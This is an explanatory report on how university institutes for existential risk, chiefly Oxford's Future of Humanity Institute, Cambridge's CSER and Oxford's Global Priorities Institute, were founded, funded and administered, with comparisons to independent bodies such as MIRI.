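# How university institutes for existential risk are founded and sustained: the Future of Humanity Institute and its successors

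## What these institutes are and how a university houses them

A handful of universities have set up research institutes to study how humanity might die out, or survive in a state from which it never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge followed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford in 2018. These institutes are small. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's first researchers, who warns that his account is not unbiased. CSER lists a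 full-time team of fourteen on its *About us* page.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count under the second part of this definition, even if everyone lived through its arrival. Usage varies, and the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a page about CSER for donors, gives only the first part, a risk that "threatens the existence of our species".

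A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The institutes study both kinds of risk, partly because the same kind of event could be either, depending on its severity.

Effective altruism is a movement, with early centres in Oxford, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, was one of its founders. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective (Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They usually argue that if humanity survives,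 far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction could be worth more than a large benefit to the present generation. People who reject this argument can still think extinction worth studying, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough. The institutes had no single position on the argument. The publications in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* include both "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk".

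Field-building is the work of turning a neglected question into a research area. Sandberg describes its stages as persuading other researchers that the topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, founding organisations and, if all goes well, helping to steer money and interest towards the field. FHI's work on artificial intelligence roughly followed these stages. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its members then began to publish at AI conferences, partly because people in that field doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

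### The main institutes

| Institute | Founded | Host | First major funder | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | James Martin 21st Century School, Oxford | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge; within the Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 | Not named in its own account | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge; within the same institute since 2023 | Leverhulme Trust, £10m over ten years | Open |
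| CHAI | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 over five years | Not confirmed; a five-year renewal dates from January 2021 |
| GPI | 2018 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Not named in its own account | Closed end of July 2025 |

FHI's first funder and its host were different parts of Oxford. The Oxford Martin School, which the IT entrepreneur James Martin endowed, provided the first money. The school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of its direct funding to 2012. The Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI's closing page calls the institute's "organizational home", hosted it until it closed.

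Founding dates can also mislead, because researchers may start years later. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launched CSER in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. The Leverhulme Centre's original ten years run out in 2026, but the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists directors and staff for both Cambridge centres in 2026.

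### Who employs, who approves

An institute of this kind is part of a university and is not a legal person in its own right. Oxford's closure statement, quoted by a commenter in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, describes FHI as "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy". The legal person is the University, a corporation since 1571 according to the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure*. The University employs the institute's staff, signs its contracts and holds its bank accounts.

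An institute at Oxford sits below several layers of authority. Congregation, an assembly of just over 5,000 academics and senior staff, is sovereign, and Council is the main executive body. Four academic divisions under Council take the day-to-day decisions on finance and planning, according to the University of Oxford's *Governance and finance*. Faculties and departments belong to these divisions, and a University of Oxford chart of reporting lines places Philosophy in the Humanities Division.

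Oxford's 39 colleges are legally independent of the University, each with its own statutes, endowment and governing body. Many of their fellows also hold University posts, but the University's financial rules do not bind the colleges, and no college hosted FHI.

An institute's host unit is the faculty or department that recruits and manages its staff and administers its money. At Oxford, the University is the legal employer, while the faculty or department recruits staff and manages them day to day, according to the University's *Section 2*, a handbook for the grades that include researchers. The University of Oxford's *Responsibilities of Heads of Department*, issued by the science division in 2023, lists duties that include signing letters of appointment for research staff, reviewing and approving applications for research funding, allocating rooms, setting budgets and taking a leading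 role with donors. This list applies only roughly to philosophy, which has a board and a chair where a science department has a head, but an institute's director will encounter the same powers in any host unit.

Suppose that a donor offers an institute £150,000 to pay a researcher for two years. The rules are in the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), and what follows is the wording of August 2023, which applied in FHI's last months. (The University of Oxford has amended them since, most recently in August 2026.)

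If the money is a gift, nobody may accept it or agree to conditions before consulting the University's Development Office, because it exceeds £20,000. Staff must also review whether the donor is acceptable. Smaller gifts count as one once their total reaches that sum. The regulations call for particular caution when a donation depends on specific individuals doing the work. That is awkward for a young institute, because its donors may well be giving to support one person's work.

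An application for a research grant must go out through a central office called Research Services, which also negotiates the terms. Before that, the host unit does its own checks. The Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences, for instance, asks for a complete application six working days before the funder's deadline and at least two working days for its head to sign. Only a few officers, such as the Registrar and the executive director of Research Services, may sign research contracts or delegate that power.

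A head of unit can commit up to £100,000 of ordinary expenditure, a divisional board up to £1m and a central planning committee up to £5m. Anything larger goes to Council. The host needs written authority from the personnel office before it can issue an employment contract. Its staff also help choose whom to hire. According to Ough, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the Faculty staff assessing him at his interview in the Faculty's Ryle Room.

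### Soft money and permanent money

Soft money means grants and gifts that end on a set date. A university's permanent budget continues from year to year, and so do the posts it funds. Bostrom gave Ough a caricature of a philosophy faculty in which someone teaches ancient philosophy, retires forty years later, and is replaced by another person who teaches ancient philosophy. In such a faculty, nobody has to justify the subject again when a post becomes vacant.

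Institutes for existential risk have depended mostly on fixed-term grants. FHI opened with three years of funding. CHAI's first grant, from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), ran for five years from August 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years, which more than doubled the annual sum, from about $1.1m to about $2.4m. Even a director's post can depend on a gift. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on large-scale risks, says on its grant page *University of Cambridge* that its support let CSER fund a five-year post for the director who started in July 2023, and that recruitment would otherwise have been impossible.

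When outside funding pays for a post at Oxford, the job ends when the funding does. The University's regulations forbid a longer contract, except for a special open-ended type that the University can terminate. Before a contract ends, the University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* has the department consult the employee at least three months ahead and send formal notice one month ahead. Employees with at least two years' service also get help finding another post at Oxford, and redundancy pay if their own post no longer exists and they don't find another.

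None of this was peculiar to FHI. The University of Oxford's *Our responses to your questions*, written for a support hub for fixed-term researchers, describes a "large population" of staff who come to Oxford to work on projects. Hosts have some discretion in how they treat these staff. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences' *Policy for transfer from fixed term to open-ended externally funded contracts* (2022) lets the department consider moving staff to an open-ended contract after four years' service if there is a reasonable prospect of more funding, though the post still depends on outside money.

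### Why a rich institute still needs its host

Even when a university institute finds its own donors, their money goes to the university, and the institute can spend it only through the university's staff and under its rules. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into its account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the University had approved it. The office then jokingly used "the Oxford" as a unit of work. During the pandemic, an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, was offered philanthropic money to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project. The expansion never happened because the University found it too difficult to accept the money, in part because the project required hiring outside software engineers.

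The largest case is Open Philanthropy's £13.3m grant in 2018. Sandberg writes that the donation was then the largest in the Faculty's history, and that much of it stayed unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring. These accounts come from FHI's side, and the University has declined to give its own in any detail. Still, the bottleneck they describe follows from the rules. More money means more posts, contracts and purchases, which all go through the same few people in the host unit, and a grant to the institute does not by itself add staff to that office.

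A university has reasons to be cautious about an institute it hosts, even if it does not dislike the institute. The University bears part of the risk when an institute moves fast, because it owes the redundancy pay when a grant ends and answers to the funder for how the institute spends the money. The regulations make the head of the host unit responsible for checking that an award covers the commitments that come with it.

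The value of what the institute gets in return is harder to measure. The host supplies rooms, payroll, access to doctoral students (whom FHI began to fund in 2018) and the university's name. The name may have been the most valuable of these, because many academics thought the subject eccentric. CSER's founders said openly that they wanted to draw on Cambridge's intellectual resources and on "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence".

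### Why the subject was hard to house

According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. The preference is reasonable, because a funder that cannot judge an idea directly can look at who else vouches for it, and a discipline largely consists of people qualified to vouch. In 2005 existential risk had no journals or professors of its own. Bostrom was looking for people who could work in areas "where there is not yet a very clear methodology", the kind of work that grant panels tend to turn down.

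Martin's money got FHI past the first obstacle, but it did not pay for much, and in the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. So FHI also took work that funders recognised. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was the Oxford part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff did what the grant required and tried to keep room for the questions they cared about. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that some of the output served the grants more than the mission. He quotes an FHI comment that private donors might see the less relevant work and take it as a reason not to give.

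The lack of a disciplinary home caused trouble with the host university as well as with funders. FHI sat in a philosophy faculty but came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI and the Faculty also judged success differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

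Later institutes had an easier start in this respect. GPI worked within philosophy, economics and psychology and published widely in their peer-reviewed journals. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of a textbook on artificial intelligence, led CHAI, so its subject had a department from the start. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for funding CHAI was that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field, an argument that needed little explanation by 2016.

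## Bringing a founder, a donor and a university together

The founder of an institute for existential risk needs researchers to show what it is for, someone to deal with the university's paperwork, and money to pay them all while the plans are still vague. FHI's founder found a donor who had already decided to give to Oxford. CSER's founders announced their centre first and looked for money afterwards. GPI's founders worked from inside FHI until Oxford recognised their institute as a separate body.

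### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. He was there by 2003 according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), though Ough's magazine article implies that he had arrived by 2001. He was about thirty and had been writing about existential risk since at least 2001. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, for people who want to use technology to improve human biology and lengthen life. He had come across James Martin, an Oxford graduate who had made a fortune by lecturing, writing and consulting on computing.

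Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped the gift could cover his own subjects and made his case to the University's development office.

Savulescu's tip and the approach to the development office are better supported than the story FHI staff tell about a dinner. In their telling, Oxford liked to seat rich donors next to interesting academics, and Bostrom talked to Martin so earnestly about existential risk and transhumanism that Martin was "blown away". Some such dinner may well have taken place, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can no longer remember which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013.

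Martin's gift became public in June 2005. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put it at £60 million, or $100 million. The Oxford Martin School also records a $100 million endowment in 2005, and a further $50 million that Martin pledged in 2009 on condition that other donors match it. Ough's figure of "more than £70 million" matches neither the first gift nor the two combined, which come to about £93 million using the conversion of the second in Newman's *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (2010). The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* describes the first gift as the largest in Oxford's history. This is true only of single gifts, because the Wolfson Foundation had given £75 million over forty years, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*.

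Very little of this money reached FHI. The endowment was meant to yield about £3 million a year for the whole of Martin's new school, and FHI's share paid for a few people for three years. But FHI started quickly. Sandberg was interviewed for his job in July 2005, a month after the gift became public, and started work the following January, whereas The Independent expected the school's research programmes to begin in October 2006. Bostrom had probably done most of his persuading before the announcement.

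The school also suited a group with no discipline of its own, because Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised. An Oxford press officer told Physics Today that it was "a virtual school in a way", without much of a physical base. It could therefore fund an institute housed in a faculty. Its announced topics included climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics, and FHI took on the long-term questions that cut across them. Sandberg recalls that Martin spoke up for the institute whenever he visited Oxford.

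Bostrom offered more than research on extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page listed four programmes: global catastrophic risks, ways to maximise human potential, the ethics of human enhancement and the impact of future technologies. Much of this was close to the work of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. FHI spent its early years inside and alongside that centre, sharing offices with it.

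### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

In the summer of 2011, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, on the way to a conference dinner. Price asked him what he was working on now. Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to get people to take the risk from artificial intelligence seriously. He said that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) writes in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he already knew the argument but had never met anyone with such solid experience of the software business who found it so pressing.

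Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and he already knew Martin Rees there. Rees was Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* was about catastrophic risk, and he worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles.

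According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Price met Tallinn privately soon after the taxi ride. Back in Cambridge, Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture, and the three agreed to found a centre when they met for it. Their website went up in June 2012.

The public launch followed in November 2012. The University of Cambridge's article described three people who had come together "to propose a new centre". A progress post from the following year, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, acknowledges that the centre was announced before it had premises or long-term funding. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the advisory board. Price told Hebden that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen such eminent people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

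After the launch, Price asked FHI about applying for grants together. FHI gave CSER high priority, and FHI's academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's acting manager under the guidance of the three founders. A seed gift from Tallinn paid for part of his time, which let FHI hire part-time staff to cover for him. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to host CSER and help with logistics.

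The sums were small. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that Tallinn had given £60,000, part of which was already spent. Another £24,000 was allowing Ó hÉigeartaigh to increase his time on CSER from 30% to 80% and move to Cambridge. Someone had also promised £50,000 a year for about three years, which was £20,000 a year less than one postdoctoral researcher would cost. All three founders had other full-time jobs. Nick Beckstead, who was a research fellow at FHI, warned readers that he might go easy on his own employer and its ally.

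Two bids for public money had failed by then. In January 2013 CSER and FHI asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed two rounds but was rejected at a late stage. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed. In comments under a second copy of his post, *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that reviewers had ranked both bids highly, but that the European one had always been unlikely to succeed because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline.

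One commenter found it odd that the founders did not put in their own money or time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, talking to funders and dealing with the University, and that Tallinn had given money and was helping with the website. He added that neither Price nor Rees was rich enough to fund a research centre, and that a centre funded by its organisers would look less reputable than one with academic grants. He thought it better that he handle the email account, the grant forms and the bureaucracy while the founders made "the connections that I can't".

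This arrangement took a long time to produce a research centre. When Hebden wrote in April 2015, CSER was still a network of people rather than a place, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had just raised enough for its first three postdocs. He told her it was a misconception that a university funds a centre because famous people set it up.

### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI's founders had an easier start because they could work from inside FHI. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, became its director, and William MacAskill was one of its first researchers. Michelle Hutchinson, who had a doctorate in applied ethics from Oxford and had run Giving What We Can, did the operational work. In December 2017, a few weeks before GPI opened, she described the process in *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), a podcast episode from the career advice nonprofit 80,000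 Hours.

An early grant for an operations person funded her own post. She said other seed money was not hard to find, because effective altruism already had donors who cared about these questions. GPI won some small grants from academic funders but no large ones. She thought this might be because the team had applied in a hurry to see whether large sums were easy to get.

GPI received its first money before Oxford recognised it. The plan had to pass about seven committees, and going from an idea to an institute took a little under two years. Until then FHI officially employed Greaves, and GPI could not hire quickly even when it had a candidate and the funds.

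The founders used the time to settle what the institute would be, and dropped its original name, the Institute for Effective Altruism. Hutchinson gave several reasons. The name suggested that the institute would advise individuals, but the founders also wanted to address governments. The effective altruism movement was young and might change its own name within a few years, and an institute at a very old university could not easily follow. The founders also wanted researchers to come without preconceptions. Oxford was content with the change but, by her account, had not asked for it.

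GPI's founders released a research agenda in December 2017, together with job advertisements, according to a post listed on the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. Earlier academic work on effective altruism had mostly asked whether people should try to do the most good. The founders wanted to assume that someone has already decided to try, and ask how they should do it. One of their questions was how to compare saving a life from malaria now with averting a pandemic centuries from now, given that the person saved today may also have descendants.

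The main gifts became public in April 2018. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* credits Open Philanthropy with over £2 million, the financier Luke Ding with over £1 million, and the investor Shamil Chandaria with £1 million. The two private gifts together roughly equalled the foundation's, but neither Oxford nor the foundation calls them matching gifts, and nothing suggests that any gift was conditional on another, as Martin's pledge of 2009 was. Ding's money secured the core posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and their colleague Andreas Mogensen. Chandaria's was for the institute's long-term stability. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars as uses of the foundation's grant, and gives the total as £2,410,953 over five years, including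 a supplement from 2019.

GPI's founder and funder already knew each other. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was a former FHI researcher and had questioned Ó hÉigeartaigh about CSER's finances four years earlier. GPI also had a member of Open Philanthropy's staff on its board.

### Who brought what

| | FHI | CSER | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Oxford's name; Martin's advocacy | Rees, Price's chair, the advisory board | Greaves and MacAskill's Oxford posts |
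| First money | Martin, through his school | Tallinn, £60,000 | A grant for Hutchinson's post, then Open Philanthropy, Ding and Chandaria |
| Ideas | Bostrom | Tallinn on AI, Rees on biotechnology, Price on philosophy | Greaves, MacAskill and earlier work in effective altruism |
| Daily labour | Bostrom and his first hires | Ó hÉigeartaigh, with a little help from the host's administrator | Hutchinson |

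In each case the first money came from donors who did not need a panel of specialists to approve the subject, but their relationships to the ideas differed. Martin was broadly worried about the century ahead, and Bostrom persuaded him, or his school, that FHI fit that concern. Tallinn brought the idea to Price. GPI's donors often already accepted effective altruist conclusions, and Hutchinson said that some of them wanted academics to write up those conclusions well enough to persuade other people.

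CSER had by far the most distinguished names and was by far the slowest to start. Its first researchers began nearly three years after the launch, whereas Sandberg started at FHI about seven months after Martin's gift became public, and GPI was hiring when it opened. The eminence of CSER's founders won them a hearing and an advisory board, but not money for salaries. None of the founders could leave their other jobs, so the centre's progress depended heavily on how many days a week it could afford to employ Ó hÉigeartaigh.

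His role and Hutchinson's are easy to overlook because founding stories tend to be about the people who had the idea. Both had been close to research before they turned to management, and they took over work that professors would otherwise have had to do or that would not have been done at all. FHI's founding in 2005 is harder to judge because the surviving accounts hardly mention who did its paperwork.

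### A sociological theory of new fields

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) offer a theory of how efforts like these succeed. They treat changes in scholarship as the work of movements, much like political ones. Members of such a movement organise to advance a fairly coherent programme that clashes with what people in their field normally expect. The movement is political, whatever its subject, because it competes for posts, money and attention. Frickel and Gross give four propositions about when such movements emerge and prosper, which they call a starting point rather than the result of a full survey.

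The theory was known to people close to the three institutes. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel about it in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Muehlhauser had also advised CSER and offered it some of his volunteers. Frickel told him that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances, and that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science.

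According to the theory, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their time. CSER fits this well. Rees was one of Britain's most eminent scientists, and Price complained that scholars were leaving extinction risks outside "serious" investigation for merely sociological reasons. GPI fits fairly well too, since its founders held posts at Oxford and thought that academic incentives pushed people into narrow specialisms. FHI does not fit, because its founder was a postdoc, and the person with the status and the complaint about specialisation was Martin, a businessman and author. If he counts as a high-status intellectual, so does almost any donor with opinions. This is a problem for the theory because FHI came first, and the movement had already emerged by the time Rees and Greaves founded their institutes.

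The theory also predicts more success where a movement has access to money, jobs and prestige. All three institutes had some of each, but that is weak evidence, since a body without posts or funds would not count as an institute. The differences in speed are better evidence. CSER had plenty of prestige but little money, and it stalled until the money came, which suggests that these resources do not readily substitute for one another. The three cases differ in too many other ways to support a firmer conclusion.

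The theory also predicts that places where members can spend time with possible recruits help a movement, and this prediction fits the institutes best. FHI was such a place for the two later institutes. It supplied CSER's manager and GPI's first home, and one of its researchers later handled Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to GPI. After opening, GPI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. The theory is less informative about meeting donors. Price met Tallinn because both were going to the same conference dinner, and Bostrom heard about Martin from a colleague, so ordinary academic social life seems to have brought in donors in the way that, according to the theory, it brings in recruits.

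Frickel and Gross's remaining proposition is that a movement does better if its members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. The founders clearly believed this. Bostrom presented extinction alongside the ethics of enhancement, which philosophers already discussed. Hutchinson and her colleagues chose a neutral name. At CSER, Rees told Hebden that he wanted more and better-directed technology, and called this "responsible innovation".

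It is harder to show that the framing worked. Price thought that AI risk had become much more mainstream by 2015, partly thanks to CSER, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in the meantime and would have had some effect of this kind anyway. Outsiders did not always adopt the founders' framing. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) describes a panel at which Lalitha Sundaram, one of the centre's early postdocs, recalled seeing press articles about "supermen saving the world" in her first week there and worrying that people would dismiss the centre as a vanity project. At the same event, Tallinn said that the field's reputation had greatly improved, and partly credited having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one title.

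### The attempts that failed

Three successes cannot show what makes a founding succeed. Suppose twenty groups had tried since 2005, each with a respected professor, a willing donor and a hard-working manager, and seventeen had failed. The other three would look just like FHI, CSER and GPI, and anyone who studied only those three would conclude that the combination works. Frickel similarly told Muehlhauser that case studies give rich detail about a single instance but do not support general conclusions. He wanted research that compared disciplines, countries and kinds of university.

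There seems to be no detailed public account of a team that had a founder and a donor for a university institute on existential risk but failed to open it. Such failures leave few records because a group that never opens has no staff to write its history, and neither a donor nor a university has much reason to publicise a refusal.

Hutchinson discussed two earlier movements with Wiblin and colleagues, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule). Both drew press attention from the 1970s but did not grow much. She suggested that one reason was that cryobiologists and chemists tended to shut them out. Enthusiasts had dismissed the scientists in these fields and had received publicity before much of the science was done. She feared that effective altruists could irritate academics in the same way.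 Her model to follow was neoliberal economics, which had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but became dominant a few decades later, partly because its supporters set out to build a base in universities.

These brief sketches come from someone with a lesson to draw, and they concern whole movements rather than institutes. But the two failures are useful to compare with FHI, because some of the same ideas and people ended up there. Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with nanotechnology, became one of its senior researchers. Bostrom and Sandberg came from transhumanist circles in which freezing the dead was a respectable topic, and FHI's first web page mentioned molecular manufacturing. So philosophers, funded by a donor, took up ideas that chemists and cryobiologists had resisted. That supports the theory's claims about framing and resources. But philosophers may also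 have been more receptive simply because they were asked what would follow if a proposed machine worked, which gave them no reason to object, as a chemist could, that it wouldn't.

CSER's European bid allows a closer comparison, since the people and the subject were the same and only the funder differed. The research council rejected the bid after months of review, by which time a private donor had already agreed to fund CSER. Without Tallinn's £60,000 and the gifts that followed, CSER might have remained a website with an advisory board.

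## Choosing the university and the department

A founder with a willing donor does not strictly need a university, because the donor can fund a nonprofit directly. One organisation concerned with risks from AI has worked that way since before FHI existed.

### A university or an independent organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum. In 2015 its funding came mainly from individual donors. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry he edited that year for the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky said MIRI specialised in supporting technically able people from outside academia and basic research that might not lead to publications for a while. He said it could also run other projects without academic overhead or a larger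 bureaucracy.

People inside Oxford made the same complaints as Yudkowsky, who was not a neutral judge of his own organisation. Sandberg writes that FHI's early members felt strongly constrained to produce papers that other academics would recognise. He also says that FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, meaning something like a postdoc from an elite university, and that this sometimes stopped it from hiring people from under-represented groups. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, but under the constraints Sandberg describes, the institute probably could not have hired him.

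A university also hires through a fixed process and pays on fixed scales. An independent organisation can make an offer the same week it finds someone, and can raise the salary if an AI company is bidding for the same person. It can also spend a grant as soon as the money arrives, without going through a university office. But it has to run its own payroll, accounts and legal work, which in a group of five might take up most of one person's time.

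In return, a university mainly offers its reputation. Bostrom made the case for Oxford in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints. He described the university as a "big creaky wheel", but one with hiding places where odd projects can grow, and where "our spandex costumes / blend in with the scholarly gowns". Price argued in Cambridge's announcement of CSER that one of the world's oldest great scientific universities could give the subject "prominence and academic respectability".

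The university's name may also help an institute reach governments. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to give evidence or present their work, and Bostrom addressed a meeting at the United Nations. But Sandberg places the growth of FHI's policy work in the years just before the pandemic, when the institute already had a bestseller and some of its topics were gaining wider acceptance, so Oxford's name was probably one of several causes.

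Doctoral students are a clearer advantage, because a nonprofit can offer students internships but cannot normally admit them to a doctorate or examine them. The scholarships that FHI began to award in 2018 went to Oxford students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. FHI funded the students and gave them a second research community, while their own departments trained them. This helped a field with few experts reach people from other disciplines at low cost. A university also already sponsors visas for foreign staff and subscribes to journals, both of which a new nonprofit has to arrange for itself.

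Funders do not seem to have insisted on either model. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI, an independent institute, over $14.7 million by July 2022, and it awarded CHAI, a university centre in the same town, about $17.5 million in its grants of 2016 and 2021. MIRI worked near the Berkeley campus, according to Arbital's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy hoped that CHAI, as a well-funded centre at a major university, would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI research, which MIRI could not easily have done from outside a university.

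In 2026 some eminent academics founded independent institutes. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. RESI, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to do for AI safety what modern cryptography did for secrecy, by defining precisely what "safe" means and inventing mechanisms that provably meet the definition under stated assumptions. In September Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who had won a Fields Medal in July, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027.

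Both institutes keep much of what academics like about universities. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Tsimerman's institute will hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a mathematics department would, but will publish results as lecture notes or blog posts when peer review would take too long. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem first. A Fields medallist can say that more easily than a new postdoc who needs a publication record. RESI acknowledges this difficulty in *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* and promises to support the credit and careers of junior researchers, because its culture puts sharing ahead of being first to publish.

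The case for independence has probably grown stronger since 2005, at least for founders like Goldwasser and Tsimerman. Bostrom was a postdoc writing about human extinction, and he needed Oxford's reputation. Goldwasser and Tsimerman already have reputations of their own, and their subject no longer needs much defending. A young founder without a famous prize, or one working on a risk that still sounds eccentric, is in much the same position as Bostrom was.

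### What ties an institute to a place

Founders who do want a university have usually set up their institutes at the one that already employed them. Bostrom was working at Oxford when Martin's funding became available, and GPI's founders had Oxford posts. Price met Tallinn shortly before taking up his chair at Cambridge, but that job still determined the location before the centre existed.

A senior patron can also determine which university hosts an institute. Rees's standing in Cambridge would have helped a centre at another university less, and it was still bringing in money about ten years after CSER was founded. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a donor who discovered CSER at that time through his friendship with Rees and was glad of the chance to do something about risks that had begun to worry him.

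Some donors choose the university themselves because they want to give to the one they attended. Martin, for example, had decided on Oxford before Bostrom made his case. When a donor does this, the founder doesn't have to look for a host but has to work wherever the donor studied. Tallinn had no such tie, and he gave to Cambridge, where Price and Rees were.

A university that already has an institute in this field may be more likely to get the next one, even if the first remains small. The Leverhulme Trust awarded its £10 million to Cambridge for a proposal developed with CSER's executive director, according to the announcement on the Future of Life Institute's site. CSER was then small and had only just hired its first researchers, but it gave Cambridge someone who could help write a convincing bid. GPI grew out of FHI in a similar way.

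Prestige is the hardest factor to isolate. Founders often mention it, but most of them already worked at famous universities, so their institutes would have opened there even if they hadn't cared about reputation. A founder who left one university to start an institute at a more prestigious one would be better evidence, but none of the founders of FHI, CSER, GPI or CHAI did that.

### Berkeley: the centre follows the professor

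Russell was the Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering at Berkeley and had talked with Open Philanthropy several times about support for his work. When the foundation made risks from AI a major priority for 2016, they began discussing a new centre at Berkeley. The foundation in effect chose the university because Russell worked there. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

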